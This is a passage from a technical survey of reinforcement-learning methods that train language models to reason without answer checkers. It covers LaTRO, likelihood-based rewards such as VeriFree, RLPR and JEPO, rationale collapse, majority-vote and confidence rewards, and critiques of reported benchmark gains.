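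The model would have learned less from the same samples under outcome RL. If Rationale 1 alone had led to a correct answer, RLOO would have given it an advantage of 1 and both failures the same advantage of −0.5. If all three sampled answers had been wrong, every advantage would have been zero. LaTRO's advantages do not depend on which answers the model samples, because it computes the reference answer's probability directly. *GeneralThinker* (2026) adopts the same log-likelihood reward to avoid the sparse feedback of a right-or-wrong check.

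The last row of the table is the answer term. For a one-token answer with probability p, the gradient of log p with respect to that token's score is 1 − p, so it is largest after the rationales that make the known answer least likely. In the robe example, this term trains the model to write "3" after reasoning that ends in 4. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* objects that LaTRO gives the term a fixed weight of 1 whatever the quality of the rationale, and so may teach the model to disregard its own reasoning.

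The rationale term works against that by making bad rationales rarer as training goes on, so the model learns from fewer of them. Training on the same questions many times carries a less obvious risk. If the model memorises the answers and gives them high probability after any rationale, the rewards become nearly equal and the rationale term provides little signal for favouring better rationales. A uniform rise in the rewards does no harm, since RLOO subtracts the average. Chen and colleagues did not train a version without the answer term, so it is unknown how much either problem matters in practice, or how much of LaTRO's gain comes from better rationales and how much from better use of them.

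### Training setup and results

Chen and colleagues trained three models: Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Mistral-7B, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. All three were already instruction-tuned, so the results provide little evidence about pretrained-only models, although the abstract refers to latent reasoning in "pre-trained LLMs". They trained each model separately on GSM8K (7,473 training and 1,319 test questions) and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams (1,119 training and 1,172 test questions). On ARC-Challenge, the model had to write out the text of an option, not its letter.

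For each question, LaTRO has the model write 16 rationales at temperature 1, each limited to 500 tokens. A rationale ends when the model stops or begins a set phrase such as "The answer is". The training program then appends the reference answer and computes that answer's probability. If a rationale hits the limit, LaTRO subtracts a constant 2 from its reward. If the limit had cut off Rationale 1 in the worked step, its reward would have dropped from −0.30 to −2.30 and its advantage from 1.975 to −0.025.

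Training ran for up to six passes over GSM8K and twelve over ARC-Challenge. Sampling 16 rationales per question for six passes over GSM8K produces about 717,000 in total. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that sampling this many could take too much compute for very large models.

The baselines were the untrained model and a supervised fine-tuned one. "Vote" in the table means a majority vote over eight samples at temperature 1, and the single responses use greedy decoding.

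| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K, single | GSM8K, vote | ARC-Challenge, single | ARC-Challenge, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, untrained | 72.9 | 74.0 | 85.1 | 86.0 |
| Phi-3.5, supervised | 75.8 | 77.1 | 81.0 | 80.5 |
| Phi-3.5, LaTRO | 87.6 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 87.5 |
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 47.8 | 58.2 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| Mistral-7B, supervised | 57.2 | 59.9 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| Mistral-7B, LaTRO | 67.3 | 73.8 | 74.3 | 78.9 |
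| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 76.8 | 79.7 | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 73.2 | 74.7 | 77.0 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LaTRO | 80.1 | 87.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 |

On GSM8K, the single-response gain averages 12.5 points, ranging from 3.3 for Llama to 19.5 for Mistral. The gain is larger for models that did worse at answering directly in the earlier measurement, where Mistral was the worst of the three and Llama the best. On ARC-Challenge, the average gain is about one point. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models had little room to improve there because they already answered the questions well, with or without reasoning.

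A bowling question illustrates the improvement in Mistral. Binkie scored 90, and Frankie scored 15 more than twice that. Before training, the model split this into two equations, F = B + 15 and F = 2B, which gave Binkie a score of 15 instead of 90, and it answered 45. After LaTRO, the model computed 15 + 2 × 90 = 195. But correct answers do not always come with sound reasoning. Asked to order ice, water and steam by temperature, the trained Llama chose the right option after a rationale that put both ice and water at about 0°C. The reward checks only whether the text makes the reference answer likely, not whether the steps are sound.

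#### Response length and number of votes

Chen and colleagues ran two further experiments with Phi-3.5 on GSM8K. In one, they varied the limit on response length at test time from 200 to 1,000 tokens. Accuracy levelled off at about 500, so truncated responses probably do not explain much of the main result. A 200-token limit lowered accuracy, but much less for a model trained under that limit, because it had learned to write shorter rationales.

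They illustrate this with the opening problem about 16 glasses. Under the 200-token limit, untrained Phi-3.5 ran out of tokens after correctly finding the $3 price and the split into eight full-price and eight discounted glasses. The model trained for short rationales paired the glasses at $8 a pair, multiplied by eight and got $64. Both models could evidently solve the problem, and training made the second concise enough to finish within the limit.

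The other experiment varied the number of votes from 1 to 32. The trained model reached about 90% with eight votes, and further votes added nothing. Voting still helps after LaTRO, and it helps Llama more than before, adding 6.9 points to the trained model's score with eight votes and 2.9 to the untrained one's. Part of that difference may come from the sampling temperature. The votes were drawn at temperature 1, which LaTRO also uses in training, and the untrained models might have scored better with votes drawn at a lower temperature.

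### How much of the gain holds up

Some of the reported gain comes from how Chen and colleagues picked the final models. They kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the test set, which favours checkpoints that got lucky on those questions. With 1,319 questions and accuracy near 80%, one GSM8K score has a standard error of 1.1 points. If the checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the best of six would beat the average by roughly 1.4 points on GSM8K, and the best of twelve would beat it by roughly two points on ARC-Challenge. The real bias is probably smaller, since checkpoints of one model tend to miss the same questions. It could still account for the whole one-point gain on ARC-Challenge, where Mistral's single-response improvement amounts to two or three questions, but not for gains of 15 or 20 points on GSM8K.

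The supervised models also had their checkpoints chosen on test accuracy, so that comparison is fairer in this respect, but it has other problems. On GSM8K, the supervised models learned from the worked solutions supplied with the dataset. ARC-Challenge has no such solutions, so the supervised models were trained and tested on naming an option without reasoning. LaTRO beats them there by 5.2 points on average, but the untrained models, which were allowed to reason, also beat them by 4.2. Most of LaTRO's lead on ARC-Challenge therefore comes from being allowed to reason when the supervised models were not.

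The GSM8K comparison is sounder, and it shows that a model can learn more from its own rationales than from solutions someone else wrote. Llama even got worse with supervised training, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overfitting. But STaR would have been a more informative control. It uses the same data as LaTRO, including all 7,473 reference answers, so comparing the two would show whether the likelihood score helps.

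#### Against a better-used starting model

The untrained scores come from one greedy response to a question followed by "Let's think step by step". Taking a vote among eight responses would be a stronger baseline, and so would a prompt with worked examples. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) tests all three models on GSM8K with eight examples, using one evaluation pipeline, and reports 86.2% for Phi-3.5-mini, 54.4% for Mistral-7B and 82.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Hugging Face's model card *Phi 3.5 mini instruct* confirms that the Mistral model is the version LaTRO used. For Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's model card *Llama 3.1 8B* lists 84.5%, and *Seek in the Dark* (2025) lists 83.4% with a few-shot prompt.

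| LaTRO's single-response lead on GSM8K (points) | Phi-3.5 | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over one untrained response | +14.7 | +19.5 | +3.3 |
| Over eight untrained votes | +13.6 | +9.1 | +0.4 |
| Over one untrained response with eight examples | +1.4 | +12.9 | −2.3 to −4.4 |

For Llama, the trained model's lead over the untrained model's vote is about five questions out of 1,319, and the untrained model with worked examples does better than the trained one without them. On ARC-Challenge, Meta reports 83.4% for the untrained model with no examples, which is slightly higher than the 83.0% after LaTRO, although the answer formats may differ.

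A forum thread shows how much Llama's score depends on the evaluation. In *GSM8K Evaluation Result*, the user tanliboy could not reproduce the 84.5% and got 77.0% with five worked examples and 77.8% with eight. A reply reported 82.3% with five examples after turning on the chat template, the formatting that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. With eight examples in Meta's style, the score was 85.4%. The weights were the same throughout, but the scores differed by up to 8.4 points, more than twice LaTRO's gain on this model. LaTRO's untrained baseline, 76.8%, is just below the lowest of these scores.

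Eight worked examples in the prompt recover nine tenths of LaTRO's gain on Phi-3.5 without any training. Voting barely helps the untrained model, so LaTRO's contribution looks much larger when voting is the baseline. Phi models may be especially sensitive to prompts. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* mentions that putting "##" before the question noticeably improved the earlier phi-3-mini on many benchmarks. For Phi-3.5, LaTRO mostly elicited on a bare question what the model could already do with a better prompt, which is useful because the prompt no longer needs the examples.

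These comparisons are imperfect because the published scores come from other pipelines, worked examples can teach a procedure as well as a format, and the LaTRO models might also have scored higher with examples in the prompt. When both sides get eight votes, the trained Llama leads by 7.3 points, which suggests that training helped. Still, the comparisons show that the 12.5-point average gain does not measure how much reasoning only training could draw out.

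The Mistral result is the most convincing because its gains are far larger than checkpoint selection could explain. One response from the trained model scores nine points higher than a vote over eight responses from the untrained model, and thirteen points higher than the published score with worked examples. This fits the premise that the untrained model could often have produced a good rationale but seldom did. It doesn't show that the untrained model could have solved every newly solved problem, because a vote over eight responses can miss a correct answer that appears only once, and Chen and colleagues did not measure pass@k.

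Llama's gain may have been small because GSM8K left it little room to improve. In *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026), outcome RL with GRPO raised a Llama-3.1-8B model from 69.7% to 82.0% on the same benchmark. This isn't a controlled comparison, since that run started seven points lower than LaTRO's and ended two points higher, but both finished slightly below the untrained model's scores with eight examples in the prompt. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* tests the likelihood reward more directly and reports that JEPO is competitive with outcome RL on questions whose answers a program can check. When answers are short and known, the model's own probability for them appears to work about as well as a checker.

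## Choosing how to turn the answer's likelihood into a reward

LaTRO rewards a rationale with the log-probability of the reference answer, but the probability itself can also serve as the reward. If a rationale raises the answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, the probability reward grows by 0.009 and the log-probability reward grows by about 2.3. If the probability rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the two rewards grow by similar amounts, 0.09 and about 0.10. The choice therefore matters most when the answer's probability is very low, as it almost always is for long answers.

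### The options

VeriFree (Zhou and colleagues, *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*) uses the answer's raw probability as the reward. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. *NOVER* (2025) bases its reward on perplexity, the inverse of the tokens' geometric mean probability. JEPO (Tang and colleagues, *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*) scores a group of rationales together.

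The table applies each formula to a ten-token answer with one hard token. Without reasoning, the model gives the hard token a probability of 0.05 and the other nine 0.99 each. An idle rationale leaves these probabilities unchanged. A useful one raises the hard token's probability to 0.50 but lowers the others to 0.94 each. T is the number of answer tokens, c_t is the probability of token t, and G is the number of rationales in a group.

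| Reward | Formula | Idle rationale | Useful rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability (LaTRO) | Σ_t log c_t | −3.09 | −1.25 |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σ_t log c_t | −0.309 | −0.125 |
| Raw probability (VeriFree) | Π_t c_t | 0.046 | 0.286 |
| Average token probability (RLPR) | (1/T) Σ_t c_t | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| Perplexity (NOVER), lower is better | (Π_t c_t)^(−1/T) | 1.36 | 1.13 |
| Multi-sample bound (JEPO) | log[(1/G) Σ_i Π_t c_i,t] | −1.80 for the pair | −1.80 for the pair |

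All the rationales for one question are scored on the same answer, which has T tokens, so they rank the same whether the tokens' log-probabilities are summed or averaged. Compared with summing, averaging only gives less weight to questions with long answers.

#### VeriFree

VeriFree is the closest to outcome RL. If exactly one string counts as correct, the chance that a sampled answer earns the outcome reward is that string's probability, which VeriFree uses directly as its reward, so the two methods have the same objective. If a rationale makes the correct answer 30% likely, outcome RL gives a reward of 1 three times in ten and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time, which makes its updates less noisy.

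VeriFree also multiplies the answer term by the answer's probability. In the previous section's worked step, LaTRO pushed the answer token's score up by 0.18, 0.80 and 0.95 after the three rationales. VeriFree would push it up by 0.15, 0.16 and 0.05, so it does little to teach the model to write the right answer after reasoning that points to a different one.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with answers shorter than seven tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject multiple-choice test, rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for outcome RL with a separate model checking the answers. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the two methods scored almost the same, at 46.9% and 47.0%.

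#### RLPR

Yu and colleagues object that a product of probabilities is too sensitive to a single low value. Token probabilities of (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9) differ little, but the second product is five times the first, while the averages are 0.54 and 0.55. A single low value may mean only that the model would have used a synonym. However, the average can be too insensitive, as in the ten-token example, where it does not distinguish a useful rationale from a useless one.

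RLPR also subtracts the score the answer gets with no rationale, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. The subtraction alone would not affect the advantages, but the clipping does, because every rationale that lowers the answer's score gets a reward of zero.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions outside mathematics. Its average score over seven benchmarks rose from 40.9% to 53.6%, compared with 52.6% for outcome RL and 49.4% for their reproduction of VeriFree.

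In *DARL*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that such rewards tie the model to the reference answer's wording. *DARL* adds a bonus when the model's own answer is less probable than the reference by no more than a set margin. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised RLPR's average over six benchmarks from 50.0% to 51.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was 0.1 points.

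#### JEPO

LaTRO averages the logs of the answer's probability, and JEPO takes the log of the average probability. For the two rationales in the table, the average of the logs is −2.17 and JEPO's bound is −1.80. JEPO's bound is closer to the log-probability of reaching the answer at all, and it tightens as G grows. JEPO favours groups that contain at least one rationale that works. Tang and colleagues found that, with groups of four on MATH, this bound worked better than the average of the logs.

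### One comparison under equal conditions

Most of these methods beat the alternatives in the papers that introduced them, but VeriFree did worse when other people reproduced it. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski and colleagues at Meta compared the main options in one training setup, using two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, and four datasets. MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (39,000) have short answers that a program can check. Alpaca, which contains general instructions, and NuminaProof, which contains mathematical proofs, have about 50,000 examples each, mostly with long answers.

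The table shows two of the four short-answer settings, with 32 rationales per question and results averaged over two runs. "Sampled" means temperature 1.

| | Qwen, MATH: greedy (%) | Sampled (%) | Perplexity | Llama, DeepScaleR: greedy (%) | Sampled (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.2 | 16.6 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 137.3 |
| Outcome RL | 55.9 | 55.4 | 8.3 | 28.6 | 28.5 | 16.9 |
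| Log-probability | 56.8 | 44.2 | 1.6 | 32.4 | 18.0 | 2.3 |
| Average log-probability | 56.1 | 42.5 | 1.6 | 32.2 | 18.3 | 2.3 |
| Raw probability | 56.5 | 53.3 | 5.9 | 31.8 | 28.5 | 10.3 |
| Average token probability | 57.4 | 47.3 | 2.0 | 30.8 | 21.7 | 3.7 |
| Fine-tuning, no rationale | 18.3 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 2.7 |

Under greedy decoding, the likelihood rewards roughly match outcome RL. They beat it in 14 of 16 comparisons across the four settings, but by less than two points everywhere except with Llama on DeepScaleR. Some of the large rise over the untrained models probably comes from learning how the dataset writes its answers, because Kwiatkowski and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference string exactly.

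Switching from greedy decoding to sampling at temperature 1 lowers Qwen's accuracy on MATH by about 13 points when it is trained with a log-probability reward, but barely changes it after outcome RL. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding is always right and sampling is right 60% of the time. A log-probability reward falls without limit as the reference answer's probability approaches zero, so training leaves some probability on every plausible answer. A raw-probability reward is almost the same whether the right answer has a probability of 0.01 or zero, and training with it produces more concentrated predictions.

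The same tendency explains the perplexities. A perplexity of 1.6 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.6, and 8.3 to about 0.12. Low perplexity matters if someone uses the model's probabilities to measure confidence, but it doesn't help a user who only reads the answer.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested JEPO only with groups of four. They saw no strong difference from plain log-probability under greedy decoding and judged that JEPO's extra complexity wasn't justified.

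### When rationales shrink to nothing

On the long-answer datasets, models mostly failed to learn when the reward was the answer's raw probability. Before training with this reward, Llama gives a typical token of a NuminaProof answer a probability of about 0.28. At that rate, a 200-token proof would have a probability, and therefore a reward, of around 10^−112.

The model did learn from the log-based rewards, but it stopped reasoning. The table gives results for the log-probability reward. Lengths include formatting tokens, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues give fine-tuning without a rationale a length of 5 tokens.

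| | Rationale length before (tokens) | After | Perplexity before | After | Fine-tuning, no rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 474 | 9 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 226 | 5 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 134 | 14 | 3.85 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 84 | 17 | 4.04 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

Once the rationale is gone, the model learns only from the answer term, and the method becomes ordinary fine-tuning that uses more compute. The matching perplexities confirm this. Average token probability and JEPO gave nearly the same result, although JEPO kept a 34-token rationale for Llama on NuminaProof.

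#### Explanations

The best-supported explanation is that, at the start of training, longer rationales for a given problem tend to go with a lower log-probability for the reference answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found this by sampling 1,000 rationales for each of 100 problems from the models before training. Pooling all the NuminaProof rationales hides the pattern, but RLOO compares rationales only within a problem, so it pushes the model towards short ones. The correlation did not appear for raw probability, whose values are too small to show it.

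Rationales also shortened at first on MATH and DeepScaleR, but there they grew back. Kwiatkowski and colleagues cannot fully explain why rationales for long answers don't. Long rationales may take longer to improve because it is harder to tell which of several hundred tokens helped, but then a penalty on short rationales should have worked, and it didn't. Another possibility is that the model can work things out internally while it writes a long answer, so a separate rationale adds little. Tang and colleagues similarly note that the rationale for a short answer contains the solution steps, while the rationale for a proof tends to be an outline that leaves most of the work to the proof.

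#### Remedies that failed

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three remedies:

- A stronger KL penalty kept rationales longer, but the reference answers became less likely than under plain fine-tuning.
- A penalty for every token below a minimum length, with minimums from 100 to 500 tokens, had the same result.
- A "warm start" first trained the model to write reference answers after fixed rationales of its own, so that it got used to having them there. Rationales then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity was no better than with fine-tuning.

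#### JEPO's contrary result

Tang and colleagues trained 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models on proofs from the same source. Models trained with JEPO assigned held-out proofs a higher likelihood than fine-tuned models did, both after equal passes over the data and at the end of training. Tang and colleagues trained about ten times longer than Kwiatkowski and colleagues, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Rationales may therefore help on long answers if training continues long enough. The evidence is limited because JEPO used more computation per pass over the data and nobody graded the proofs the models wrote.

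JEPO learned much more slowly when the answer term had a lower weight, and it did not work well on proofs when Tang and colleagues averaged the log-probability over the answer's length. The same averaging did little harm in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' runs with plain log-probability. The results probably differ because averaging inside JEPO's bound changes how much each rationale counts.

### Rewards designed against collapse

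Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, blame the choice of reward for the shrinking. An average over tokens consists mostly of easy tokens, so an empty rationale can score well. Their preferred reward weights each token by how hard it is without a rationale:

R = Σ_t w_t · c_t, with w_t proportional to −log(probability of token t with no rationale)

In the ten-token example, the hard token gets a weight of 3.0 and each easy one gets 0.01. The idle rationale now scores 0.24 and the useful one 1.58, whereas they tied under the plain average. Like RLPR, the method gives zero to any rationale that does no better than having no rationale.

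Wang and colleagues trained three models that had only been pretrained, using 200,000 question-answer pairs from a general instruction-tuning collection. The table gives GSM8K accuracy and the mean over nine benchmarks. The means are recalculated from the individual scores because the published means for the two Llama models don't match those scores.

| | Llama-3.2-3B: GSM8K | Mean of nine | Mistral-7B: GSM8K | Mean of nine | Llama-3.1-8B: GSM8K | Mean of nine |
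|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 31.7 | 34.5 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 29.0 | 43.3 |
| Log-probability | 22.3 | 32.0 | 8.3 | 37.6 | 54.0 | 46.5 |
| Raw probability | 37.0 | 33.2 | 56.7 | 45.1 | 54.3 | 45.7 |
| Average token probability | 33.0 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 43.7 | 65.0 | 48.8 |
| Geometric mean | 46.0 | 37.3* | 57.0 | 47.0 | 70.3 | 53.0 |
| Weighted by difficulty | 49.3 | 38.2 | 63.7 | 46.3 | 76.0 | 54.5 |

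*The published mean. The individual scores average 35.4.

The average-token-probability reward collapsed quickly on both Llama models, producing short and repetitive rationales, while the redesigned rewards kept rationales long. The geometric mean resists collapse because a single token with near-zero probability sharply lowers the whole score. It also did nearly as well as the weighted reward, and better on Mistral, without making the hardest tokens noticeably more probable, so focusing on hard tokens is not the only reason these rewards work.

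In Wang and colleagues' study, log-probability did worse than fine-tuning on two of the three models, although Kwiatkowski and colleagues found it the only reward that worked everywhere. For long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured the likelihood of the reference text, which a model can raise without reasoning, while Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on new tasks. Models also learned from raw probability in Wang and colleagues' runs. Those runs used GRPO, which enlarges tiny differences in reward, whereas Kwiatkowski and colleagues used RLOO, which does not.

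### Scoring the answer the model wrote

All the rewards so far score one reference string, so they give no direct credit for a correct answer in other words. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, score the answer a that the model actually wrote, using M sampled rationales z_j and the reference answer y:

R(a) = Σ_j π(a | x, z_j) · π(y | x, z_j) / Σ_j π(a | x, z_j)

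This reward is the average probability of the reference answer, with most weight on the rationales that make that answer likely. If the reasoning behind the model's own answer also leads to the reference answer, the reference answer scores well. For the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the reference answer "No", the model phrased its answer ten different ways in 16 attempts. An exact-match check would accept only "No", but this reward gave credit to all ten phrasings.

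Wrong answers can also get credit. One training question asks how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in 3. The correct answer, 14, scored 0.752, while 13 scored 0.313 and 94 scored 0.00004. Xiao and colleagues attribute the score for 13 to its closeness to 14, but the formula doesn't measure numerical distance. More likely, rationales that lead to 14 also leave some probability on 13, because miscounting by one would give 13.

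After training with this method on 50,000 questions outside mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 52.3% over six benchmarks, compared with 51.7% with a rule-based checker and 48.4% with VeriFree. When the training data was MATH, the rule-based checker was slightly ahead, 51.1% to 50.8%. Averaging the two rewards gave the best result in both cases, by 0.2 and 0.3 points. The benchmarks were all mathematics or multiple choice, so they don't show how much the method helps with free-form answers. Training the 4-billion-parameter model also took longer with the method, 67.4 hours with 16 rationales per score compared with 54.7 hours with the rule-based checker. Using four rationales reduced the method's training time to 55.6 hours and lowered the average by only 0.7 points.

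### Rewards from plain text

Some newer methods follow Quiet-STaR in taking the reference answer from ordinary text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) have the model reason before it predicts the next token, and use outcome RL to reward correct predictions. They report that next-token accuracy kept improving with more training compute.

*RLP* (2025) uses a likelihood reward instead. For a rationale z written before token x_t, the reward is

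r = log p(x_t | earlier text, z) − log p̄(x_t | earlier text)

where p̄ comes from a slowly updated average of the model's own weights and sees no rationale. The reward is positive only if the rationale makes the next token more likely than that baseline does. Training Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way raised its average over eight benchmarks by 19%.

A one-token answer avoids the very low probabilities of long answers, but many next tokens are easy to predict without reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model predict the next segment of text, which gives it more to reason about but again requires judging a longer answer.

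### Which reward to use

The choice depends mainly on how long the reference answers are and how often the base model already reaches them.

| Reference answers | Base model's success rate | Reward to try first |
|---|---|---|
| A few tokens | Regular successes | Raw probability if users will sample at temperature 1, log-probability if the model's confidence matters |
| A few tokens | Close to zero | Log-probability |
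| A phrase with many valid wordings | Some successes | Conditional expectation reward, with a rule-based checker where one exists |
| Paragraphs or proofs | An exact match is practically impossible | Ordinary fine-tuning as the baseline, then a geometric-mean or difficulty-weighted reward |

The evidence is strongest for short answers that the model regularly gets right, where every likelihood reward gave similar accuracy under greedy decoding. The advice for success rates close to zero rests on how logarithms behave, because none of these experiments tested such questions separately. For long answers, it helps to track the length of the rationales from the first training steps. If it falls to a few tokens and stays there, fine-tuning would give the same model with less computation.

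## Training without answers by rewarding agreement or confidence

Two kinds of self-reward need only questions, not reference answers. Majority-vote rewards favour the model's most common answer, and confidence rewards favour responses the model generates with little uncertainty.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned the majority vote into a training reward. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, and it handles each question in four steps:

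1. Sample 64 responses and extract the final answer from each.
2. Take the most frequent answer as the label.
3. Keep 32 of the responses, and reward each one with 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if not.
4. Update the model with GRPO, and use the updated model for the next vote.

Suppose a group of eight responses gives the answers 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9, 20 and 31. The most common answer, 12, becomes the label, although only three responses gave it. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so GRPO gives each response with the answer 12 an advantage of 1.29 and each of the others an advantage of −0.77.

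If 12 is correct, outcome RL would have made the same update. If 15 is correct, outcome RL would have given the two 15s an advantage of 1.73, but TTRL makes them less likely and the three wrong 12s more likely. The wrong answer may then win the next vote by a larger margin, a cycle that *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. If all eight responses are wrong, outcome RL provides no training signal, while TTRL still trains the model towards 12.

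Zuo and colleagues applied TTRL separately to each benchmark. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers.

| Accuracy (%), before → after TTRL | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
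| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The starting scores for the Qwen2.5-Math models are low. Karan and Du got 69.0% on MATH-500 from the same 7-billion-parameter model without further training, by sampling at a low temperature. Against that baseline, TTRL's gain falls from 37 points to 14.

Results by difficulty support the same conclusion. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH's five levels and 22.3% on the hardest, so something other than difficulty was lowering its scores. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, under a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems alone, the average fell to 624 tokens and accuracy on them rose to 71.2%. Accuracy on the hardest level rose only to 39.2%.

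#### Training on the questions used for testing

TTRL trains on the benchmark's questions without their answers, then measures accuracy on the same questions. This makes sense for someone with a fixed batch of questions to answer, but unlike an ordinary test score, the result doesn't measure how the model does on questions it hasn't trained on.

The natural baseline for TTRL is a vote by the untrained model, which also uses many samples of the same questions and no answers. On every benchmark, a single response from Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with TTRL was more accurate on average than a vote over 64 responses from the untrained model. On MATH-500, TTRL also came close to the accuracy of RL on the same test questions with their true answers. TTRL requires considerable computation, though. With 80 passes over the AIME questions and 64 samples per question in each pass, it generates 5,120 responses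 per question.

Testing whether the model learned something general requires questions it was not trained on. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark at a time and found that accuracy on the others rose too. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. They trained with a majority-vote reward on the MATH training problems and tested on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-3B improved from 54.4% to 63.6%, the same accuracy as with outcome RL, so the gains from voting do not depend on training on the test questions.

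Training settings are also hard to choose without answers. Zuo and colleagues report failed runs on AIME 2024 with an unsuitable temperature or batch size. The model's uncertainty stayed high throughout those runs, a warning sign that a user could notice without knowing the answers.

### Other ways to count agreement

Majority voting gives the second most common answer the same reward as a stray guess, which *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises as a loss of information. EMPO, introduced in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), keeps more of this information by rewarding each response with the share of the group that agrees with it. In the group of eight, the 12s receive 3/8, the 15s 2/8 and the others 1/8. The GRPO advantages are then 1.15, 0 and −1.15, so the update does not push the second most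 common answer up or down.

EMPO also groups answers by meaning. For mathematics, fixed text-matching rules decide which answers are equivalent. For free-form questions, a small language model can judge whether two answers imply each other, so "No" and "It is not" count as one answer. The method skips questions on which the responses nearly all agree or hardly agree at all. It measures disagreement by semantic entropy, where p_c is the share of responses with meaning c:

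H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

The group of eight has a semantic entropy of 1.49, compared with 0 if all eight agreed and 2.08 if every answer were different.

Zhang and colleagues kept the training and test questions apart. Training with EMPO on 20,000 mathematics questions raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over several mathematics benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%. The conference version of *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reports a similar gain, from 33.7% to 51.6%. Training on 18,000 questions from many subjects raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Pro from 32.1% to 50.1%. The model gave free-form answers in training, but MMLU-Pro is multiple choice, so this result doesn't measure how good its free-form answers became.

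Co-Rewarding, which Zizhuo Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the model answer both the original question and a reworded version. The majority answer to each version becomes the label for responses to the other. This makes the model less likely to be rewarded for an error that depends on one particular wording, but it can still be rewarded for a misconception that persists across both. Other variants change how much a vote counts. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) uses a majority answer as a label only when agreement is strong, and otherwise uses the samples mainly to identify answers to discourage.

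### Three measures of confidence

Confidence rewards ignore the final answer and use the probabilities the model computed while writing. For a response of T tokens, let p_t be the model's distribution over its vocabulary of V tokens at step t, and y_t the token it wrote. The three usual measures are:

- Self-certainty: (1/T) Σ_t KL(U ‖ p_t), where U gives every token the same probability, 1/V. For one step this equals −(1/V) Σ_v log(V · p_t(v)), and higher values mean more confidence.
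- Token entropy: H(p_t) = −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v), summed or averaged over the steps. Lower values mean more confidence, so the reward is its negative.
- Sequence log-probability: Σ_t log p_t(y_t), which depends only on the tokens the model wrote.

The table computes the first two for a single step with a four-token vocabulary, using natural logarithms.

| Distribution | Self-certainty | Entropy |
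|---|---|---|
| Flat: 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Peaked: 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 |
| Two-way tie: 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.42 | 0.71 |

Both measures give the peaked distribution a higher confidence than the flat one. The tie, however, counts as much less certain than the peaked distribution under entropy but more certain under self-certainty. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it rises mainly when unlikely tokens become even less likely. With a real vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, nearly all of the score comes from tokens the model would almost never write.

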